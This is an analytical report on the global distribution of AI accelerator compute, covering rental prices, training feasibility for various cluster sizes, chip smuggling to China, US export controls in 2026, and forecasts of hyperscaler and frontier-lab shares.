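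Japan's ABCI 3.0 opened to users in January 2025 and has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, equivalent in compute to about the same number of H100s. That is less than 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If a hundred research groups shared the machine equally, each would have about 61 GPUs.

Singapore committed S$270 million, roughly US$200 million, to expanding its National Supercomputing Centre and related training. Spent entirely on Blackwell racks at just under $50,000 per GPU, that would buy about 4,000 GPUs, or 10,000 H100e. Singapore also set aside S$150 million to help companies obtain compute. A programme of this size can support a country's researchers and test commercial models, but SpaceX receives about as much money from Google and Anthropic every three days.

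Some private firms buy much more than this. XTX Markets ordered 1,680 GPU servers from Dell at about $327,000 each, a price that suggests eight Blackwell GPUs per server. That would be 13,440 GPUs, or about 34,000 H100e, more than five times the size of ABCI 3.0. Tesla has 120,000 H100e of training capacity. XTX wants the chips mainly for trading and Tesla mainly for driving and robotics, so they add to the number of large owners but not necessarily to the number of developers of general-purpose models.

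Start-ups that want to compete with the leading laboratories usually rent. Fortune (2025) named Poolside, a French start-up, alongside Meta and OpenAI as a source of growth in CoreWeave's backlog. Reflection's lease from SpaceX is better documented, and is evidence that a newcomer can obtain a large cluster. Its $150 million a month would cover about 46,000 H100e at the price Google is paying, or about 120,000 at more typical contract prices.

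### Rental prices and waiting times

Cloud companies publish hourly prices for customers who pay as they go, but large customers negotiate contracts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* explains that these contracts usually commit the customer to a minimum amount of spending in return for dedicated capacity and support. Published prices are therefore roughly what a university laboratory pays, but OpenAI may pay a very different price.

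SemiAnalysis surveyed prices for long contracts in August 2025, and Epoch AI found that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. The last column shows the survey prices raised by that amount, so its figures are approximate.

| GPU | Price per hour, August 2025 | After a 30% rise |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | $1.70 |
| H200 | $1.60 | $2.10 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | $4.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | $5.15 |

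At $1.70 an hour, a research group with a $1 million grant could rent 67 H100s for a year. In practice it would get fewer, because small customers usually can't get the rates offered on long contracts.

Google's payment to SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is more than twice the estimated price of a GB300 in the table. The difference may be partly because the lease includes other services, and because a customer that needs 110,000 GPUs in one place at short notice has few alternatives. Start-ups have to bid against the largest users, and the lease still suggests how much those users will pay for compute that is available soon.

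Providers rarely say how many months customers must wait. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). According to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026), several customers wanted each GPU that CoreWeave switched on, and the company expected margins on new contracts to be five to ten percentage points higher than in recent quarters. Prices late in the year were therefore probably higher than those in the table.

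A shortage also lets the provider choose its customers. CoreWeave's finance chief said the company was prioritizing strategically important opportunities with attractive returns, and adding new customers while deepening existing relationships (quoted in Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* (2026)). Some newcomers can therefore still get capacity, most likely those with plenty of money. The shortage may last, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

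### What a cluster of a given size can do

Running a model that someone else has trained and released is the least demanding use. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of memory, just enough for a one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, and ABCI 3.0 could run 766 copies. Renting eight H200s at $2.10 an hour each costs about $147,000 a year. Serving millions of people takes far more hardware, but a hospital or ministry could run a strong model for its own staff.

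The strength of the models a buyer can run depends on which weights developers release. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models. A buyer of ten racks can therefore run models close to the frontier, as long as other organisations keep publishing their weights.

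Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of data, needs little more. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, a billion tokens require

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{9} = 2.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

If each H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 20% of its 8-bit peak, 64 of them can do the arithmetic in less than three hours. A very large model may need more than 64 GPUs just to fit in memory during training, and reinforcement learning can take many times as much compute. Even so, universities and ordinary firms can do useful work with a cluster of this size.

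Training a capable model from scratch is the next step up. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At $1.70 an hour, that would cost $4.7 million. The same year, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, one of the largest runs then known. XTX's order is for about twice that capacity.

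Frontier runs have since moved well beyond this. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For $N$ H100e and a run of $C$ operations, the time in days is

$$\frac{C}{N \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 86{,}400}$$

A 90-day run of Grok 4's size needs about 160,000 H100e. The table applies the formula to real holdings, and its last column adds one more year of growth at the historical rate. The V3 column uses DeepSeek's GPU-hours directly. All the times are for a whole cluster working on one model, with no efficiency lost as the cluster grows.

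| Holding | H100e | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 4 | Five times Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 19 days | 6.5 years | 32 years |
| XTX Markets' order | about 34,000 | 3.5 days | 14 months | 6 years |
| Reflection AI's lease | 46,000–120,000 | 1–2.5 days | 4–10 months | 1.6–4.3 years |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 1 day | 4 months | 20 months |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 10 hours | 52 days | 8.5 months |

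Japan's machine could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in under three weeks if it ran nothing else. It couldn't repeat Grok 4's in any useful time. Reflection and Tesla could complete a run of that size within a year, but by then the leading developers would probably have moved on to newer models. The table also overstates what the smaller holdings can do, because a company that trains for months on all its chips can't use them to serve customers or try out new ideas.

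A laboratory also needs more compute than one training run uses. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use most of their development compute on experiments before the run that produces the released model. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025. The 90-day run above takes 347 million H100e-hours, which cost about $590 million at $1.70 an hour, or $1.6 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX. A start-up that raises the money for one such run can still afford far fewer failed experiments than its competitors.

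### Training across several sites

The comparison so far treats each cluster separately. New training methods may let organisations combine clusters that are far apart, and the smaller owners in the table could then pool their compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several data centres that it owns or rents, from decentralised training, in which independent contributors supply the compute and nobody has central control.

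Both rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites then combine their changes. Ordinary methods combine them after every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each copy train for many steps first, often reducing synchronisation by a factor of up to 500. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, using GPUs on different continents that synchronised once every 38 minutes.

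The data volumes look manageable for much larger models. If a site sends one byte for each parameter every 38 minutes, a 10-billion-parameter model needs a connection of about 35 megabits per second, and a one-trillion-parameter model needs about 3.5 gigabits per second. A professional data centre can buy a connection of that speed.

The best argument that scattered compute could become frontier compute is that owners could pool their machines. About 26 machines the size of ABCI 3.0 would together have the 160,000 H100e needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Each member of the group could use its existing power supply, and none would need a 100-megawatt site. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, as a precedent for pooling on this scale. It had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, but those were consumer machines doing very different work, so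 the number doesn't measure training capacity.

Pooling doesn't reduce the total compute required, so all 26 owners would have to set aside their machines for three months and agree on what to train. A year later, at the historical rate of growth, they would need about 130 machines. Money is also a limit. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million, which at $1.70 an hour would pay for only a quarter of one run the size of Grok 4.

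The largest owners can use the same methods. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, before the start-ups reached any comparable size. CoreWeave had more than 1.5 gigawatts of active power in 51 data centres in mid-2026 (CoreWeave 2026). That averages about 29 megawatts per site, or roughly 25,000 H100e at the density of OpenAI's Abilene data centre. A tenant that could train across all of them would have about 1.3 million H100e, eight times as much as the 26 supercomputers. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead because they can quickly adopt any method that works and will still have more chips.

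Smaller groups may gain most in post-training, the stage that turns a trained model into a useful assistant or improves its reasoning. Kryś and colleagues consider it particularly suitable for slow connections, and a group can start from an open model instead of paying to train one from scratch. Early results are modest. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect post-trained this way, appeared to perform worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be the reinforcement learning itself rather than the distance between the machines.

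## Checking whether accelerators reach the declared buyer

Estimates of who owns and uses accelerators start from recorded sales, so they are wrong if the recorded buyer passes the machines to someone else. Export officials call this diversion when it breaks the rules. In the publicly known cases, most of the chips appear to have gone through a server maker or a smaller Asian cloud company. Part of the demand outside the hyperscalers therefore probably came from China.

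### Why resale chains are harder to oversee

A hyperscaler that buys 3,000 racks signs a handful of contracts, installs the racks in buildings it will run for years, and publishes audited accounts. If 300 companies buy ten racks each, inspectors have 300 owners to identify, and some may be new firms with no track record. Server brands and dealers add more transfers between the chipmaker and each owner. Nvidia has records of the first sale but depends on its customers to report the later ones. The machines may also cross several borders, and investigators from one country can't enter a warehouse in another without permission.

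Suppliers can't visit every customer, so large orders get most of the attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that reportedly reached the Chinese market.

### US export rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it allowed limited exports of certain accelerators, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to users in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the recipient must vet its own customers to prevent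 unauthorised remote use.

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in another country. Since November 2023 the requirement has covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the companies themselves are located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this still applied.

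The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. US export controls therefore did not bar a data centre from renting chips to customers in places where it could not have shipped them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

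BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule has two main parts, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

- Suppliers need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries.
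- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or roughly four GB200 racks. That is small by frontier standards, since 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run. Operators can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work across sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources as one system.

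The next table applies the rules to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A dealer sells servers to the Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since 2023 |
| A Malaysian neocloud buys ten racks for Malaysian customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| A US cloud company buys ten racks for the same customers in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report |
| A Norwegian neocloud buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2026 |
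| The same neocloud buys 500 H100s for that purpose | No, if it provides no other capacity to such customers |

The exporter reports monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

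Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change the terms. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may not be safe.

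### How much compute reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers physically brought 660,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for official sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so smuggling in those two years may have exceeded all official sales since 2022. Adding chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers brings the legal total to a little over a million H100e, which would make smuggled chips about a third of all the compute in China.

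The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments, a plea deal and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$S = \frac{A \times r}{q}$$

where $A$ is the alleged amount, $r$ is the share of it that really reached China and $q$ is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median for $q$ is 25%, and its median result is 530,000 H100e. Together these imply that $r$ is a little under a half. Keeping $r$ there, the total would be about 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling had come to light and less than 170,000 if 80% had.

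No one knows the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its estimate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The upper limit of that estimate is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

The second approach starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each one handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

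Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the models' errors are largely independent. The errors may be correlated, because several brokers appear in the evidence for both models. The true total may therefore be more likely to fall below 290,000 than the headline range suggests, and the first model's own range extends down to 180,000.

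Earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The table gives medians and 90% ranges in thousands of H100e, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from the figure for 2024 by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the same work. The three measurements are therefore not independent. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but its researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

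Customs records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has a reason to mislead the exporting country but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

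Two allegations make up 89% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases. One concerns sales by Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. This concentration is the best evidence that large-scale diversion runs through the channels that also supply neoclouds and ordinary firms, though it may partly reflect where investigators looked.

Smuggled chips belong in the 3.4 million H100e that Epoch AI could not assign to a named owner at the end of 2025. They would make up almost a fifth of this unassigned compute at the median estimate, and almost half at the top of the range. An analyst who assumes that all of it belongs to neoclouds, governments and firms outside China could therefore considerably overestimate their compute. The smuggled chips reached additional organisations, but many of the reported deals were for only a few hundred or a few thousand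 chips.

### The Supermicro indictment

In 2026 the US Department of Justice indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested a company executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, which sent them to China. The charges are against individuals, and the allegations remained unproven when Epoch AI described them in April.

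The indictment is more specific about a smaller amount, alleging that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of hardware reached China, or up to about 141,000 H100e.

If the allegations are true, Supermicro would have recorded these machines in its accounts as ordinary sales to a company outside China. The $2.5 billion in orders equals about an eighth of Supermicro's sales in its September 2026 quarter alone, so the orders might not have stood out in its published totals. Checking whether the buyer had a building and enough electricity could have exposed the problem before delivery. BIS put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the case became public.

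### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, mostly Blackwells, equivalent to 111,000 H100s.

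The GPUs missing from the catalogue could have been in storage, in transit or at a site the inspectors had not visited, so their absence does not show that they were smuggled. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

In a separate allegation, the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If so, the chips were in Malaysia, where the records placed them, but the user was Chinese. Before November 2026, such an arrangement could be legal, depending on who owned the chips and who the customer was.

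US officials have been looking into Megaspeed for two years. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this sequence:

- Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.
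- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, months before the broad request in May, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

The departments published their statement because press reports had given a different picture. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Both accounts could be true, since agencies often defer to prosecutors who take over a case. The joint statement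 doesn't mention Nvidia's lawyer, and both departments have an interest in defending how they handled the matter.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell them any item covered by US export rules and will probably not get one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November. Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still under way when BIS acted (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

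Even the list shows how hard it is to track a group of companies across borders. BIS listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that only two belonged there. It said the third, an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, did not run or rent a data centre in Malaysia.

The affair has also led US lawmakers and states to ask whether Nvidia skirted export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. Separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, and *The Wall Street Journal* could not establish its precise focus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry may be unrelated to exports, but a correction to the amount or timing of Nvidia's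 sales would change every chip count estimated from its revenue.

### What the available checks can show

Customer vetting happens before delivery, when a supplier can still refuse the sale. The supplier asks who owns the buyer, where the money comes from, which building will house the machines and who will use them. Dell already checks many of these points because it wants to be paid. Vetting works best against a buyer whose claims don't match its resources, as prosecutors allege of Company-1. It works less well against a real cloud company with data centres, because the supplier can't tell from the application what the company will do a year later.

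Vetting can continue down the chain if cloud companies identify their own tenants. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like this just to know how Chinese companies use American compute. The new threshold for rentals makes identification necessary in practice, since a cloud company must know each large tenant's ultimate parent to add up the TPP correctly.

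An audit compares records that should agree, such as imports, sales, inventories and electricity bills. It can show that chips are missing but usually not where they went. Electricity records are especially useful because they are hard to explain away. At the power figures Epoch AI used for CoreWeave, the 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites would draw about 100 megawatts if they were running. If no utility in the region supplied that power to Megaspeed or its landlords, the GPUs were idle or elsewhere.

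Site inspections give direct evidence that equipment is present, but only on the day of the visit. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes an investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers had deceived inspectors who announced their visits in advance. Unannounced and repeat visits are harder to prepare for, but they need the local government's consent and many more inspectors. Malaysia alone had 55 data centres in operation in November and 117 projects approved. Even when every GPU is in place, an inspection doesn't show who is using them over the network.

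Location verification could replace some of those visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of $t$ seconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Someone can delay a reply and make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

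Location verification needs secure keys, a network of trusted servers and chips that are online. A chip that doesn't respond may be in storage, broken or on a private network, so its silence would be a reason to investigate but not proof of diversion. The running cost per chip should be low, which would suit small buyers. But location verification would not have settled the Alibaba allegation, because the chips were reportedly in Malaysia all along. Identifying the user also requires tenant records.

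### The burden on smaller buyers

Most compliance costs vary little with the size of the order. If lawyers, paperwork and an audit cost $200,000, that would be about half a per cent of the price of ten GB300 racks and 0.004% of a $5 billion order. For a university buying one eight-GPU server at the price XTX Markets paid, it would be more than 60% of the server's price.

Waiting for a licence can cost a buyer more than the paperwork does. If a neocloud waited three months for a licence for ten racks, it would lose almost $4 million in rent, roughly a tenth of what the racks cost, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and 80% use. A hyperscaler can move its next delivery to another country while it waits.

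Critics argue that strict rules push compute towards the largest clouds. The November rule is a good example, because a Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence for racks that Microsoft or Amazon can install nearby without one. *The Business Times* reported in November that the curbs were tilting Malaysia's data centres towards "American giants". Projects that depend on Chinese tenants are particularly exposed, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Malaysia had attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year.

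The exemption depends on nationality, however, so a small American neocloud qualifies just as Amazon does. A small buyer in France or Japan doesn't need a licence for its own use either, unless its parent company is in China or another embargoed country. American clouds can also rent capacity to start-ups and universities in the five countries, so the rule may concentrate ownership more than use, although local developers would still depend on a foreign cloud provider.

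Lax enforcement hurts small buyers too. In a shortage, every smuggled GPU is one that a legitimate customer could have bought. Smuggling also casts suspicion on honest firms in the same country. Singapore's government responded to the rule by defending the country as a trusted business hub that doesn't condone evasion of other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

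Approving an operator once, instead of reviewing each of its orders, can reduce the burden. BIS created such a scheme in 2024, the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, for trusted operators that meet certain conditions. It suits a company that expects to order racks for years, but a firm buying ten racks once gains much less because it would have to go through the whole approval process for a single purchase.

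## Forecasting how widely frontier compute will spread

Forecasting who will have frontier compute requires estimates of how fast the world's stock of accelerators will grow, who will buy the new ones, who will use them, and how many an organisation will need to compete. The number needed to compete has been growing fastest. On current trends, everyone outside the five largest hyperscalers will together own almost three times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, yet that compute could support fewer frontier training runs than before.

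### Growth of the world stock

The 3.3-fold yearly growth in world compute that Epoch AI found is an average since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reported that the compute sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

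The newer growth figure, 2.5, applies to sales rather than the total stock, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the 3.3. Chipmakers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, when the stock reached 20 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, they would be 5.0, 6.3, 7.9 and 10.0 million H100e in the four quarters of 2026. The stock would then end the year at about 49 million H100e, or 2.5 times its starting level.

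Growth could slow much further. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, expects growth to fall to 1.25x a year by 2031, mainly because of limited production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which don't reflect improvements in chip efficiency, so its growth rates would be somewhat higher in H100e.

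### From new chips to the hyperscalers' share

Let $s_0$ be the hyperscalers' share of the stock at the start of a year, $g$ the factor by which the stock grows, and $a$ the hyperscalers' share of the additions. For every chip at the start of the year, the world adds $g-1$ more, so the share at the end is

$$s_1 = \frac{s_0 + a(g-1)}{g}$$

The five hyperscalers owned 71% at the end of 2025. With $a$ at 0.55, their share after a year would be 60% if $g$ is 3.3, or 61% if $g$ is the more recent 2.5.

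The formula can also be written as

$$s_1 - a = \frac{s_0 - a}{g}$$

The gap between the hyperscalers' share of the stock and their share of purchases therefore shrinks by a factor of $g$ every year. When $g$ is 2.5, only 16% of the gap is left after two years, so forecasting ownership in a fast-growing market mostly means forecasting who will buy the new chips. When $g$ is 1.25, 64% of the gap is left after two years, so a slowdown in growth would tend to preserve the distribution of ownership that existed when it began.

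The 0.55 in the example is close to Hyperscale's share of Nvidia's recent data-centre revenue, and many forecasts would stop there. But Nvidia's split leaves out custom chips, most of which go to the hyperscalers. If Nvidia supplies a fraction $n$ of new compute, and hyperscalers take a fraction $h$ of Nvidia's chips and $b$ of everyone else's, then

$$a = nh + (1-n)b$$

Suppose $n$ is 60%, $h$ is 55% and $b$ is 95%. Then $a$ is 0.33 + 0.38 = 0.71, which equals the hyperscalers' existing share, so their share stays the same however fast the stock grows. If $b$ is 80% instead, $a$ is 0.65 and their share falls only to 0.67.

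A figure of 95% is probably too high now that Anthropic buys TPUs for itself and Huawei's accelerators go to Chinese companies. It would have been reasonable while Google kept almost all its TPUs. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the 7.9 million estimated above for all chipmakers, so Google's decisions about outside sales can noticeably change $b$.

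| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | Estimate |
| Hyperscalers' share of it, $s_0$ | 71% | Estimate, due for an update |
| Yearly growth factor, $g$ | 2.5 | Calculated from the trend in chip sales |
| Nvidia's share of new compute, $n$ | 60% | Assumption, close to its share of existing compute |
| Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips, $h$ | 55% | Nvidia's revenue split, used as a share of compute |
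| Hyperscalers' share of other chips, $b$ | 80% | Assumption, the weakest input |

The value for $h$ may be a little high, because Nvidia's Hyperscale category probably includes SpaceX. Removing SpaceX would lower it to about 50%. The next table varies the last three inputs and keeps $g$ at 2.5 in both years.

| Scenario | $n$ | $h$ | $b$ | $a$ | Share, end of 2026 | Share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
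| Nvidia's split applied to all chips | – | – | – | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| SpaceX removed, more custom chips sold to outsiders | 60% | 50% | 70% | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Central case | 60% | 55% | 80% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| Hyperscalers keep nearly all custom chips | 60% | 55% | 95% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Custom chips also gain on Nvidia | 50% | 55% | 95% | 75% | 73% | 74% |

The hyperscalers' share of compute will most likely fall modestly. For it to drop below half in a single year, they would have to buy no more than 36% of new compute. If they still bought 80% of the chips made by companies other than Nvidia, they could buy only about 7% of Nvidia's.

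### From owners to users

The same growth rates help forecast how much compute the leading developers will use. If a developer's compute grows by a factor $f$ while the world's running compute grows by $g$, its share is multiplied by $f/g$. In May 2026 Epoch AI gave the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

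By November the growth rates had changed. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The table is based on the assumptions that each company's compute grows as fast as its spending and that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

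| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | World, running | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 16 | 18% |
| 2026 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 39 | 25% |
| 2027 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 98 | 35% |
| 2028 | 47 | 76 | 246 | 50% |

The 2026 row is consistent with outside forecasts, cited by Epoch AI, that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, that would be 4.6 to 5.5 million H100e.

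The 2028 projection is much less likely to come true. Once two companies use a large part of the world's compute, they can't keep growing faster than the total for long. Epoch AI calculates that for them to grow fourfold from that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. OpenAI already expects to slow down. Its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

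### More chips, fewer frontier organisations

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold each year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. An organisation whose compute grows more slowly falls behind the frontier, even if it buys many accelerators.

At the end of 2025, everyone outside the five hyperscalers together owned 5.8 million H100e. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, takes about 160,000 H100e, so the outside stock could in principle have supported 36 such runs at once. In the central case, outsiders own 16 million H100e at the end of 2026, 2.8 times as much. But if the frontier run has grown fivefold by then, it needs 800,000 H100e, and the outside stock can support only 20. On the same assumptions, outsiders own 42 million H100e at the end of 2027, enough for about 10 frontier runs.

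These are ceilings, since they assume that all the outside compute sits in clusters of exactly the right size and does nothing but train. The direction of change matters more than the level. The ceiling rises only if outside compute grows faster than the frontier run:

| Yearly growth of the frontier run | H100e needed, end of 2026 | Runs the outside stock could support |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 800,000 | 20 |
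| 3.6-fold | 570,000 | 28 |
| 2.8-fold | 440,000 | 36, as in 2025 |
| No growth | 160,000 | 100 |

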